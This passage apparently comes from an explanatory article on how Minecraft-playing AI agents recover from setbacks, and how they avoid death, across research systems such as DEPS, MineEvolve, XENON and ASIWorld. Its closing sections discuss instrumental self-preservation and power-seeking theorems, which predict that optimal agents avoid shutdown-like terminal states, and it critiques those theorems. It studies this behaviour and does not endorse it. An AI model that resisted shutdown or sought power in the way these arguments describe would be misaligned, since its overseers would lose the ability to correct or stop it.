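The researchers gave agents 6,000 steps, or five minutes, to explore a map of 100 by 100 blocks with mountains and a river. They divided the map into squares and recorded what share each agent reached and how often it returned to the same square. They compared STEVE-1, given the instruction "Go Explore", with four agents that each combined a method for choosing destinations with a method for walking to them.

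| Choice of destination | Walking | Map covered | Average revisits per square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-visited area | VPT, trained further to navigate | 84% | 0.4 |
| Least-visited area | Network trained from scratch | 32% | 4.5 |
| Recurrent network | VPT, trained further to navigate | 30% | 4.7 |
| Recurrent network | Network trained from scratch | 16% | 6.2 |
| STEVE-1 | STEVE-1 | 51% | 2.7 |

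STEVE-1 covered half the map but kept revisiting areas it had already explored. An agent that does this while looking for a cow fits the definition of stalled, even though it never stops walking.

The other rows show two kinds of failure. Replacing the walker while keeping the same rule for choosing destinations cut coverage from 84 to 32 per cent, which Park and colleagues attribute to the replacement's trouble with mountains and rivers. That agent had good destinations but could not reach them. The agent with the better walker and the recurrent network could cross the terrain, but it lost track of where it had been as the game went on. Both agents would do badly at walking back to the place where they died, and a success rate alone would not show which problem was the cause.

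Park and colleagues ran these tests on the surface and did not include underground navigation or obstacles such as cliffs that require a bridge, so their results do not show whether an agent can get out of a pit or a flooded cave. Better memory would probably help less there, because an agent at the bottom of a pit may have the exact location of its goal and still lack a way to climb out.

### What a longer memory changed

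MrSteve adds a memory to STEVE-1 without changing how STEVE-1 carries out instructions. As the agent plays, it stores short clips of what it sees, with the place and time of each. When it receives an instruction, it compares the text with the stored clips. If one matches well enough, the agent walks to that place and STEVE-1 carries out the instruction. Otherwise, the agent explores the area it has visited least. It repeats this choice at regular intervals.

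Park and colleagues tested MrSteve with tasks in the order A, B, A. The agent might have to get milk, then dirt, then milk again, within ten minutes. Only one place on the map had what task A required, whereas the material for task B was common. MrSteve completed the second A task much faster than the first. STEVE-1 took about as long on the second as on the first, or longer.

This resembles a return to an interrupted target, but the agent had not lost anything, and the researchers repeated the instruction. MrSteve supplied the location but did not have to remember that milk was still its goal.

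When memory is limited, it also matters which frames the program deletes. In one test, the agent spent a while near water, travelled elsewhere, and then had to return to the water. Its memory held 2,000 frames, but the journey had already lasted 3,000 when it had to go back. A program that always deleted its oldest frames had no frames of the water left, so it had to search again, and it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. MrSteve groups its frames by place, and within each place by what happened there, and deletes from the largest group. It kept some frames of the water and nearly always found its way back.

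Both kinds of grouping were necessary. A version that grouped frames only by place lost its record of zombies burning at a certain spot because it overwrote those frames with later, uneventful ones from the same spot. A version that grouped frames only by appearance confused two similar houses. In a test that lasted 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of play, the full system completed more than 80 tasks, while versions without grouping by place completed about 50 at most.

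Unlike an ordinary player, MrSteve always has access to its exact coordinates. A hand-written rule also determines whether it goes back to a remembered place or explores, so if it goes back after a setback, the scaffold is responsible for much of the recovery.

A memory like this could also store the place where a character died and dropped its tools, although Park and colleagues did not test that. But the program searches its memory only for scenes that match the current instruction, so an agent looking for diamonds would search for scenes that resemble diamonds, not the spot where it dropped its pickaxe. A person or another part of the system would first have to detect that the pickaxe is missing and give an instruction to find it.

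## Agents that plan with language models

In agents that plan with a language model, the scaffold usually detects failures itself. When a step fails, the scaffold sends the model a description of what happened and prompts it for a new plan. Recoveries are easier to follow in these agents than in VPT because the plans are in plain text, but it is harder to tell which part of the agent was responsible.

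### One round of the DEPS loop

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) shows a simple form of the loop. It joins a language model to a controller that learned to carry out short instructions by imitating recorded play. The model breaks a task such as "obtain a diamond" into a list of subgoals and notes the materials and tool each one needs. The controller then works through the list, and the model is not called again until a subgoal fails.

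Suppose that the current subgoal is to mine iron ore and the character has just worn out its only stone pickaxe. The controller gets no ore, and the failure starts a round of the loop:

1. Ordinary code describes the situation. It reads the inventory and surroundings from the game's own data and writes the relevant parts as text: mining iron ore failed, and the character has six cobblestone and two planks.
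2. The scaffold asks the model to explain the failure and shows it a few worked examples. The model may reply that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe and that the inventory has none.
3. The model writes a revised plan, which might be to make sticks, make a stone pickaxe and mine the ore.
4. If several subgoals could come next, a separate network called the selector picks one.

The selector learned from recorded play to estimate $\mu(g, s)$, the number of steps it will take to reach subgoal $g$ from state $s$. It picks a subgoal with probability

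$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\mu(g,s)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-\mu(g',s)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the subgoals that could come next. If $\mu$ counts single time steps, the selector is about 150 times as likely to pick a subgoal that is five steps nearer. An agent that needs wood in a savanna will therefore chop the acacia beside it and not look for an oak.

The scaffold forces most of this process. Its code decides that a failure has occurred, chooses which facts the model sees, makes the model explain before it plans, and passes the new plan to the controller. It also keeps the target in place. Wang and colleagues build each prompt by adding the new description $d_t$ and explanation $e_t$ to the previous prompt:

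$$p_t = \mathrm{CONCAT}(p_{t-1}, d_t, e_t).$$

The original task is in the opening prompt, so the model reads it again in every round and would have to ignore its instructions to switch to another target. The loop also has no step for giving up, whereas Plancraft has an `impossible` action. The model diagnoses the failure and writes the steps of the new plan, and it can get either wrong.

### What replanning adds

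Wang and colleagues tested the loop by limiting the number of rounds. They ran 71 tasks 30 times each at every limit. With no set limit, the prompt grew until it reached the model's maximum input length, after seven or eight rounds. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for some of the task groups.

| Example task | No replanning | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | No set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
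| Wooden door | 28.6 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Stone pickaxe | 37.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Cooked beef | 15.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| Coal | 15.9 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Iron sword | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A single new plan nearly doubled the success rate for simple tools. For iron items, the rate stayed below 3 per cent with up to five rounds of replanning, then quadrupled with two or three more.

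The gains in success rate reflect both recovery from setbacks and correction of plans that were wrong from the start, because the loop responds in the same way to a broken tool and a bad plan. Many first plans were wrong, for example because they sent the character to an ore with the wrong pickaxe. Correcting such a plan is not recovery, because the character had not lost anything.

Another experiment tested replanning with and without explanations of failure in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a bar of soap and putting it in the bath. Each version of the agent attempted ten chores five times. An agent that planned once succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts. One that could also replan succeeded in 52 per cent, and one that also received descriptions and explained its failures succeeded in 76 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from replanning.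 The descriptions and explanations added another 24 points, but with only 50 attempts per version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 42 points.

### Repairing the rest of a plan

Voyager has a more elaborate retry loop. Its language model writes a short program for the current task, and the scaffold runs it and returns any error messages to the model. In a separate call, the model judges from the character's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. Voyager chooses its own tasks, so after four failed attempts the scaffold drops the current one and asks for another. Its developers report that Voyager discovered 73 per cent fewer kinds of item without the separate check. An agent that cannot tell whether it has succeeded may move on too early or repeat finished work.

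*MineEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the finished part of its plan and has the model rewrite only the rest. After each subgoal, it records whether the subgoal succeeded, how the inventory and surroundings changed, what type of failure occurred and how much progress the character made. It turns successes into reusable procedures called skills, and repeated failures into *remedies*. A remedy states when it applies, what went wrong and what to do instead. The program rejects vague remedies such as "try again" or "be more careful".

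In one published case of recovery, the character kept moving back and forth by a bank of earth near a tree without collecting any wood. The scaffold classed this as a navigation failure, and the resulting remedy was to clear the obstacle or go around it. The model then added a step to break the dirt block in the way before collecting wood, so the agent tried a different way to reach the same target.

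Keeping the finished part of a plan makes sense if the finished steps stay finished, but a setback can undo them. If a stone pickaxe breaks on the way to iron, "craft a stone pickaxe" is already in the part that the model is not allowed to change, so the model has to add a step for crafting a second pickaxe to the unfinished part. It can do this because it also receives the current inventory, but the list of completed steps could mislead it.

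The scaffold starts a repair if too many recent subgoals have failed or if progress has dropped below a threshold. *MineEvolve* defines progress as

$$p = \lambda_x \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon_x + \mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda_v \frac{\lVert \Delta v \rVert_1}{\epsilon_v + \lVert \Delta v \rVert_1} + \lambda_g\, p^{\text{goal}},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how widely the character moved, $\lVert \Delta v \rVert_1$ is the total change in its inventory, $p^{\text{goal}}$ is progress specific to the task, and the other symbols are constants. As written, the formula counts a loss of items as much as a gain. A character that dies, drops everything and reappears far away could score well on both movement and inventory. The scaffold would then have to rely on its count of failed subgoals to notice that anything was wrong.

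The detailed records seem to help. With the same model and controller, the agent completed 37.1 per cent of the harder tasks when it built remedies from them, 30.0 per cent when the model wrote free-form reflections on its attempts, and 27.1 per cent when it had only a record of whether each subgoal had succeeded. Success also fell on all four groups of hard tasks when the agent could use its stored knowledge for the first plan but could not repair a plan later. This last comparison isolates recovery most directly, but it does not separate lost items from bad plans.

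Remedies also carry over between games. After 400 practice games, the agent had stored 143 skills and 191 remedies, and its success rate on hard tasks reserved for testing had risen from 25.1 to 35.0 per cent. It called the language model about as often as before (8.3 times per game, up from 7.8), so the gain did not come from many extra attempts.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with completed steps that are later undone. Its scaffold marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated, and only a separate checking step can change the mark. A verified requirement can be invalidated if later evidence conflicts with it. In Minecraft the evidence comes from the inventory, so the requirement for a pickaxe can be invalidated if the pickaxe disappears. If progress stops, the evidence determines whether the scaffold replans, retries, checks again, repairs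 the environment or hands over to a person.

### Correcting a wrong belief

A new plan is of little use if the agent is wrong about the rules of the game. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model often failed to correct such mistakes. When told that it had repeatedly failed to obtain an item with certain ingredients, it named the same ingredients again. Their agent, XENON, therefore stores its beliefs outside the model and uses ordinary code to correct them.

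XENON stores what it believes each item requires, starting from the model's guesses and human plans for three goals. When it wants an item, it works backwards through these requirements and lists whatever its inventory lacks. For each item it also counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded ($S$) and failed ($F$). It rules out an action when

$$F \ge S + 2.$$

XENON rules out an action after two failures if that action has never worked. Once it has ruled out all three actions, which takes at least six failures, it treats its list of ingredients as wrong. It then uses the ingredients of similarly named items that it has already made, and tries larger quantities each time this fails. After more than three revisions, it treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from the requirements of other items.

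The same rule makes XENON slow to drop an action that used to work. If crafting an item has succeeded 10 times, the agent needs 12 failures before it stops trying to craft it. This slowness helps keep the agent from dropping a valid action when the controller sometimes fails at it, but it would be a disadvantage if an experimenter changed the rules halfway through a game.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the agent could overcome wrong beliefs by altering the game's recipes and actions in a text version of Minecraft with a perfect controller. At the strongest setting, the number of target items the agent could obtain using its initial knowledge fell from 16 to 9. They also replaced XENON's correction code with the language model's own attempts at correction, or removed the code without replacing it. The table shows the share of 67 items whose requirements each version learned correctly.

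| Corrects ingredients | Corrects actions | Normal rules | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Code | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Code | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | Code | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | Code | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

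The model corrected actions well when the game followed its usual rules. When the actions changed, it did no better than a version that never corrected them. It had presumably learned from its training text how people obtain each item, much as GPT-OSS-20B had learned that keys mean progress. The full XENON succeeded because its code removes a failed action from the list of options, so the model cannot choose it again.

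The model had only seven billion parameters and dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models correct themselves. They do show that an agent can recover from a false belief even when its language model does not.

XENON was less successful in the full game with STEVE-1, a clumsier controller, and learned the requirements of only about 60 per cent of the items. It learned none for items that use redstone, a mineral for building circuits, because STEVE-1 could not gather the large quantities that the correction method specified. When Lee and colleagues supplied the correct requirements, XENON succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts at redstone items.

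### Searching for wood in a desert

A loop helps only if it starts in time and the model receives the facts it needs. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes an agent whose language model told it to gather wood while it was in a treeless desert. The controller, whose only input was the screen, searched until time ran out. The agent had stalled, and it needed to drop its current search and leave the desert without giving up on wood.

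The same researchers give another example of a missing strategy. An agent that has made a wooden pickaxe may wander across the surface and report that it cannot find stone, when it only has to dig down. It already has the right goal and the right tool, so a new plan that repeats the step "find stone" does not help.

The agent first tries to correct itself, and after more than three failures in a row it consults a human expert. If the expert tells it to get out of the desert, the scaffold can insert a ready-made manoeuvre, such as walking forward for ten seconds. The agent may decide when to ask, but the expert supplies the new strategy. The researchers report that this system raised success rates by 32 per cent on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70 per cent on hard ones.

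Other scaffolds might handle the desert better. The description in DEPS includes the type of landscape, so its model would at least be told that the character was in a desert. When the character makes no progress towards an item in XENON, the language model is given an image of the screen and may suggest a temporary subgoal, such as getting out of deep water. MineEvolve's progress formula might not detect the problem at first, because the character covers a lot of ground while it searches.

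### Fourteen models in one survival game

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the strongest ones. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on much newer systems in a multiplayer survival game of the same name, where characters gather food and materials, craft equipment, build shelters and fight monsters in dungeons. Food, equipment, buildings and injuries carry over from one activity to the next, so a mistake can affect everything that follows.

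The researchers put 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, into one new world at the same moment and left them there for seven hours. All 14 used the same *harness* (or scaffold), Anthropic's general-purpose coding program Claude Code, with the same instructions and tools. They had the game's guide but no ready-made strategies, web search or human help. Each could act directly or write programs that kept running between calls to the model. At fixed intervals, the harness sent every agent a short prompt to continue.

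| Setback | What counted as recovery | Agents that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation | The character's fullness fell to 1 or below and later rose to at least 30 | All that starved |
| Rejected building site | The game later accepted a site | All that had a site rejected |
| Missing materials, or a lost or abandoned fight | A later craft succeeded, or the character won a later fight | All but one |

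GPT-6 Astra never starved, so it had no chance to show that it could recover from starvation. The other agents' results are encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. A character that lost to a powerful monster passed if it later won any fight, even against a weaker monster, so it could pass without reaching its original target.

Nor did the number of attempts matter. MiMo-V2.6-Pro tried to build on invalid sites 468 times before it had seven placement commands accepted, and it received the same pass as an agent that moved to a good site at once. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

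$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An agent that chose sites at random, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time, would have about a 99 per cent chance of passing within 468 attempts. Seven hours is enough time for many guesses. Lin and colleagues report that the stronger agents usually changed their programs soon after a rejection, while weaker ones often repeated commands until one worked.

Agents did worse when no error prompted them. Ten of the 14 learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one of the five kinds of meal. Twelve filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and most of these got no further than the first or second floor of a dungeon. Five agents finished the shelter, which has 37 pieces that the game tracks with a counter. The lock for its door needs only two pieces of wood and one of stone, and the guide describes it on the same page as the shelter. Of these five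 agents, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra went on to other things without fitting it when the counter reached 37.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to trouble with long chains of steps and remembering details. But they had told the agents to play the game, not to cook five meals or lock the door. An agent that skipped the lock may have forgotten it or seen no use for it, and these records don't show whether it lost the goal or never had it. The difference would be clearer if the researchers had assigned the goals and then sent an error message in only half of the cases.

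Many losses in Minecraft produce no error message. A pickaxe that falls into lava, for example, disappears from the inventory without any warning. An agent that responds well to the error message "you need a stone pickaxe" may still carry on towards the iron for several minutes before it discovers that its pickaxe is gone.

There was only one run, so chance may explain many of the differences between models. A model that starved once and recovered could have a true recovery rate anywhere above about 5 per cent. The agents also shared a world and could affect one another. Lin and colleagues say that confidence intervals would require repeated runs.

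### Dividing the credit

*MineEvolve* tested several models and scaffolds in combination, all with the same controller, STEVE-1, so they can be compared directly. JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 are earlier agents that store past experience. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, averaged over 70 Minecraft tasks.

| Scaffold | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 27.9 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
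| JARVIS-1 | 40.8 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Optimus-1 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MineEvolve | 48.4 | 52.5 | 54.9 |

STEVE-1 on its own succeeded in 7.3 per cent of runs. Replacing GLM-4.7 with GPT-5.5 added between three and seven percentage points, depending on the scaffold. Replacing the DEPS scaffold with MineEvolve added more than 20 points with either model. Crediting GPT-5.5 for the MineEvolve agent's recovery from a failed step would therefore overstate the model's contribution. However, the scaffolds also differ in how they store and reuse successful plans, so only part of that gain comes from better recovery.

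A scaffold may matter less as models improve. Wu and colleagues tested the scaffold StructAgent on ordinary computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets. It raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 27.0 to 46.9 per cent and that of the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6 to 62.2 per cent. MiniMax-M3, which succeeded on 75.2 per cent of the tasks without it, rose only to 78.9 per cent. However, MiniMax-M3 also had less room to improve, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

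The controller limits both. In a text version of Minecraft, where every valid step succeeds, DEPS completed 70 per cent of the tasks in its iron group and obtained a diamond in half its attempts. In the ordinary game, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 13 per cent for the iron tasks and 0.6 per cent for diamonds.

ASIWorld compares different models in the same harness. The agents scored between 18.5 and 48.7 out of 100 for overall progress. The choice of model therefore seems to matter a good deal when the harness contains no knowledge of the game, although a single run cannot show how much of the spread was luck. The number of actions explains little of the spread. Gemini 4 Argon came fourth with 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came tenth with 13,117.

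The programs that these agents wrote for themselves complicate the division. Suppose a model writes a routine that makes its character eat whenever it gets hungry. Every later meal follows a fixed rule, as it would if a human programmer had put the routine into the scaffold. But the model had to foresee hunger to write the rule, so it deserves credit for the routine even if it plays no part in running it.

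Removing the replanning loop from an agent does not show what its model would do unaided. Without the loop, DEPS's model receives no information after its first plan, so it cannot detect a missing pickaxe. The agents in ASIWorld choose what to inspect, so their behavior is better evidence about the models. A Minecraft experiment could provide stronger evidence by deleting the pickaxe without any message and letting the agent check its inventory. If the agent checks its tools and makes a new pickaxe before it reaches the iron, no error message can have prompted it.

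## Avoiding death and surviving the night

A Minecraft character that eats when hungry, backs away from creepers and seals itself into a hole at dusk looks as if it wants to live. According to instrumental convergence arguments, even an agent that places no value on its own life would behave this way if dying would prevent it from reaching another goal. An agent that wants only a diamond, for example, might avoid death because a dead character cannot mine. This is called *instrumental self-preservation*. An agent may also stay alive because its designers reward it for good health, because it copies careful players, or because a programmer wrote a routine for running away.

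### The argument for self-preservation

Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off. Nick Bostrom stated it in an influential, general form in 2012. Applying the argument to survival in Minecraft requires five premises.

| Premise | Example | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a goal that depends on future events | It wants a diamond and has none | It already has the diamond |
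| Its own future actions make success more likely | Nobody else is mining for it | Another player is about to bring it a diamond |
| Its end would stop those actions | The game is over when the character dies | The character reappears and carries on |
| It can tell what would bring about its end | It predicts that lava kills | It has never met lava |
| It chooses actions by their effect on the goal, and no other aim outweighs survival | It gives up some mining time to hide | Its instructions put a villager's life first |

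The premises apply equally to an agent that wants wool and one that wants a castle, and none of them requires the agent to want to live. This is why very different agents would converge on survival.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means. Goal Realization does not guarantee Goal Pursuit, because agents usually have several aims. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, an agent that wants to find a diamond before a rival does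 might accept a considerable risk of death.

He adds that warnings about human extinction or disempowerment depend on the much stronger claim that agents pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. A character's spending the night in a dirt hut is therefore at most evidence for Goal Pursuit, and only if it hides to serve a further goal.

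### A theorem about terminal states

Turner and colleagues put part of the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They asked what the best possible policy would do under most of the reward functions that a given world allows. They define the power available in a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right],$$

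where $V^*_R(s)$ is the discounted reward that the best policy collects from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$ itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The average runs over many reward functions $R$, so power measures how well an agent could do from $s$ if nobody had yet decided what it should want.

Suppose that a character can either die at once or enter a cave that leads to nine different places, and that it stays for good wherever it ends up. Each of the ten outcomes gets a random reward between 0 and 1. Death leaves only one outcome, so its power is the average reward, 0.5. At the mouth of the cave the character can still choose the best of nine, which is worth 0.9 on average. If the agent does not discount the future, death is its best choice only when death happens to have the highest of the ten rewards. With $n$ other outcomes,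 this has a probability of

$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

or one in ten here. The random draw is not essential. Anyone could take ten different rewards and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order, and death would still come out on top in a tenth of the cases.

Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such policies tend to avoid a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave and which researchers often use to represent shutdown. They also tend to avoid dying immediately in Pac-Man, although most of the reward functions in the comparison are nothing like the game's real score.

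The word "tend" refers to a count of reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Those who want an agent that accepts shutdown can deliberately pick a function from the minority. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas training usually produces policies that are far from optimal. Gaining more power is not always worthwhile either, since Turner and colleagues describe a world in which going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Thorstad concludes that theorems of this type do not establish the strong claim about disempowering humanity.

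Discounting also makes a large difference. Suppose the nine places in the cave are 600 steps away, with no reward along the route, and the agent has Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997. Their rewards then count for only about 16 per cent of their undiscounted value, and dying at once becomes the best choice for about 85 per cent of reward functions instead of 10 per cent. The example is artificial, since death in Minecraft does not normally give any reward, but it shows that an agent that heavily discounts future rewards has little reason to keep its options open.

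Krakovna and Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Many reward functions can explain an agent's behavior in training, and they may disagree about situations it has never met. If one of them makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, it must give the shutdown state a higher reward than the states among which the agent could otherwise have stayed. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these states produces another function that fits the training equally well but makes the agent avoid shutdown. With $n$ such states, each function that favors shutdown has $n$ counterparts that do not, and $n$ grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

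For this to work, the new situation must not lead back to any state the agent visited in training. CoinRun, the game in which researchers moved the coin, can meet this condition, but it is hard to meet in Minecraft because a character that survives an unfamiliar night returns to ordinary daylight, and one that dies may reappear near where its game began.

### Four reasons to hide from a zombie

The theorems don't explain why a particular agent digs into a hillside at dusk. Its designers may have rewarded it for staying healthy, in which case avoiding zombies increases its reward whether or not it has another goal.

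The agent may also be copying people, as VPT's foundation model presumably did when it ate berries and killed zombies at night. A language model can learn the same caution from text, since guides to the game often give advice about the first night.

Some agents have hand-written survival routines. Mindcraft, an open-source program that lets language models play Minecraft, includes a mode called `self_preservation`, which responds when the character is burning, drowning or badly hurt and can interrupt the model's chosen action. Despite its name, the mode contains no goal that death would frustrate. If it gets the character out of a fire, that is because a programmer wrote the response in advance.

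An agent displays instrumental self-preservation only if it stays alive for the sake of something else. The four explanations predict different behavior once survival stops being useful.

| Source of caution | After the agent has met its goal | When dying costs it no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for health | Continues | Continues while injury still costs reward |
| Copied habit | Continues | Continues |
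| Scripted routine | Continues | Continues |
| Survival as a means | Stops, unless the agent has another goal | Stops |

These are tendencies, because a habit can outlast the purpose that produced it, as when the grid-world agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Continued caution is therefore only weak evidence that an agent's caution didn't begin as a means to another goal. If the caution disappears exactly when it stops being useful, that is much stronger evidence that it did begin that way.

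### Tunnels and shelters in Crafter

In 2021, Danijar Hafner, who also led the work on Dreamer, released Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with a similar chain of tools leading to a diamond. Agents trained in it reportedly dig tunnels and build shelters, which seems like a good example of survival as a means to other goals.

The scoring makes this hard to establish. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) explains that a Crafter player earns one point for each of 22 achievements, once per game, and gains or loses 0.1 for every health point gained or lost. Players have at most nine health points, so dying from full health loses 0.9, almost the value of one achievement. A shelter that keeps zombies out therefore directly protects the agent's reward.

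Three of the achievements also encourage parts of the behavior. One is for collecting stone, so an agent may leave a tunnel just by digging for it. Another is for placing stone, and an agent that has learned to place blocks for this point might keep doing so. The third is for waking up, which requires the character to survive its sleep, and walls help it do so. In this last case, survival is a means to a goal, but the goal is only a few moments away.

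A researcher could separate these influences by training agents without the health reward and watching them at night after they have earned the points for stone and sleep. If they still build walls while other achievements remain, but stop once they have all 22, the most likely explanation is that they were staying alive in order to earn the remaining achievements.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a Crafter player. They gave it the text of Hafner's paper about the game and had it answer nine questions before every move, such as which subtasks mattered most and whether the last action had worked. It earned an average reward of 12.3, compared with 11.7 for Dreamer after a million steps of training and 14.3 for human experts. Since GPT-4 had no training in the game, the health reward cannot have shaped its behavior.

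Even so, it is not clear that the agent was cautious because survival served its other goals. When preparing notes on the paper, the scaffold prompted the model to list the objects it had to interact with or avoid "to survive in the game", so survival was one of its instructions. Without any information from the paper, the agent did about as badly as random play.

It also never placed a stone, so it cannot have built a stone shelter. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the paper not presenting stone placement as useful. An agent looking for ways to stay alive might have thought of a wall by itself, but the program that turned this agent's screen into text was unreliable in the dark, and the researchers switched off its object detector at night, when a wall would have been most useful. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its failure to think of a wall is weak evidence about them.

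### What death costs Dreamer

Dreamer's version of Minecraft makes the incentives easier to calculate, because the rewards are few and death ends the game. In the environment's public code, the game starts at dawn, time passes and creatures can appear, so a full 30-minute game should include a whole night. The agent has few ways to survive it. *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the environment's description, lists 25 actions, and none of them lets the character eat, sleep or place a torch. The character can run, hit things, dig and place dirt, so its best shelter is probably a hole covered with dirt.

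Dreamer learns about death through a number that marks whether the game goes on. When training estimates the value of a moment $t$, it uses

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the estimate gets. The number $c_t$ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if the character dies. A death therefore wipes out all later reward, and actions that lead to it look bad to the training process even without a penalty. In this sense, training treats survival as a means. The policy that results need not do so, because Dreamer's actor does not look ahead during play. It may have learned only to turn away from green figures that come towards it.

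Hafner and colleagues also reward health directly, subtracting 0.01 for each heart the character loses and adding 0.01 for each heart it regains. They did not investigate whether this helps or compare the incentive with the value of future milestones, but their figures are enough for a rough comparison.

A character that loses all ten hearts loses 0.10. The first item of each kind pays 1, which counts for less the further away it is:

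$$0.997^{600} \approx 0.165, \qquad 0.997^{766} \approx 0.10.$$

Suppose a character is certain to obtain its next item in 600 steps, or 30 seconds. If it died now, it would lose 0.165 in milestone reward and 0.10 in health reward, so the milestone is the larger reason to stay alive. The two losses are equal if the next item is 766 steps away, or about 38 seconds. Beyond that, most of the incentive comes from the health reward. Items after the next one would add a little to the milestone loss, while any doubt about reaching the next one would reduce it.

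The balance depends on what the 0.01 applies to, and the available accounts differ. The environment's description gives the penalty per health point, which is half a heart in Minecraft. The public code scales health to between 0 and 1 before multiplying its changes by 0.01, which makes the penalty ten times smaller than in the paper.

| Account of the penalty | Cost of losing all ten hearts | Distance at which one milestone is worth the same |
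|---|---|---|
| Paper: 0.01 per heart | 0.10 | 766 steps (38 seconds) |
| Environment's description: 0.01 per health point | 0.20 | 536 steps (27 seconds) |
| Public code: 0.01 for the whole health bar | 0.01 | 1,533 steps (77 seconds) |

In all three versions, the reward for a milestone influences the agent only when the milestone is about a minute away or less. Until an agent with an iron pickaxe gets close to a diamond, it therefore has almost no instrumental incentive to stay alive. If it avoids lava while searching, the health reward and earlier learning are more likely explanations than the prospect of a diamond.

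The same arithmetic discourages waiting for morning. Suppose that the next item is 30 seconds away across a dark field, and that $p$ is the chance of dying on the way. Hiding until dawn postpones the item by several minutes, which makes it practically worthless in training terms. On the paper's figures, crossing the field is better as long as

$$(1-p)\times 0.165 > p \times 0.10,$$

which holds for any risk below about 62 per cent. A human player with an iron pickaxe would hardly take such a chance. An agent trained this way could be pursuing its rewards competently and still look reckless.

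The game continues after the agent reaches the last milestone, the diamond, but only the health reward is left to gain or lose. The agent should therefore lose any caution that served the milestones and keep the caution that comes from the health reward. This prediction is untested, and Dreamer's published results could hardly test it because the agent so rarely found a diamond. It had little opportunity to learn that survival no longer mattered for reaching milestones, and may have carried on as before.

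A better test would end the milestone rewards at the wooden pickaxe, which agents would often make within a few minutes. Researchers could also leave out the health reward for half of the agents. Those without the health reward should take care until they have the pickaxe and then grow careless. Dreamer's training also gives a small bonus for varied actions, so their later movements should become more random. If they still hid from zombies, habit would be the most likely cause.

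### When death is cheap, or useful

In the ordinary game a dead character reappears, so its death does not stop it from pursuing its goal. Convergence arguments then predict caution only to the extent that death sets the agent back. Suppose that a precaution takes $h$ minutes and lowers the chance of dying by $\Delta p$, and that a death would cost $d$ minutes of progress. An agent that cares only about reaching its target quickly should take the precaution if

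$$\Delta p \times d > h.$$

Suppose a night in a shelter takes eight minutes and removes a 70 per cent risk of death. A character with a wooden pickaxe, who could replace everything in two minutes, would lose an average of 1.4 minutes by staying outside and should keep going. One that would need 15 minutes to regain its iron tools would lose an average of 10.5 minutes and should hide.

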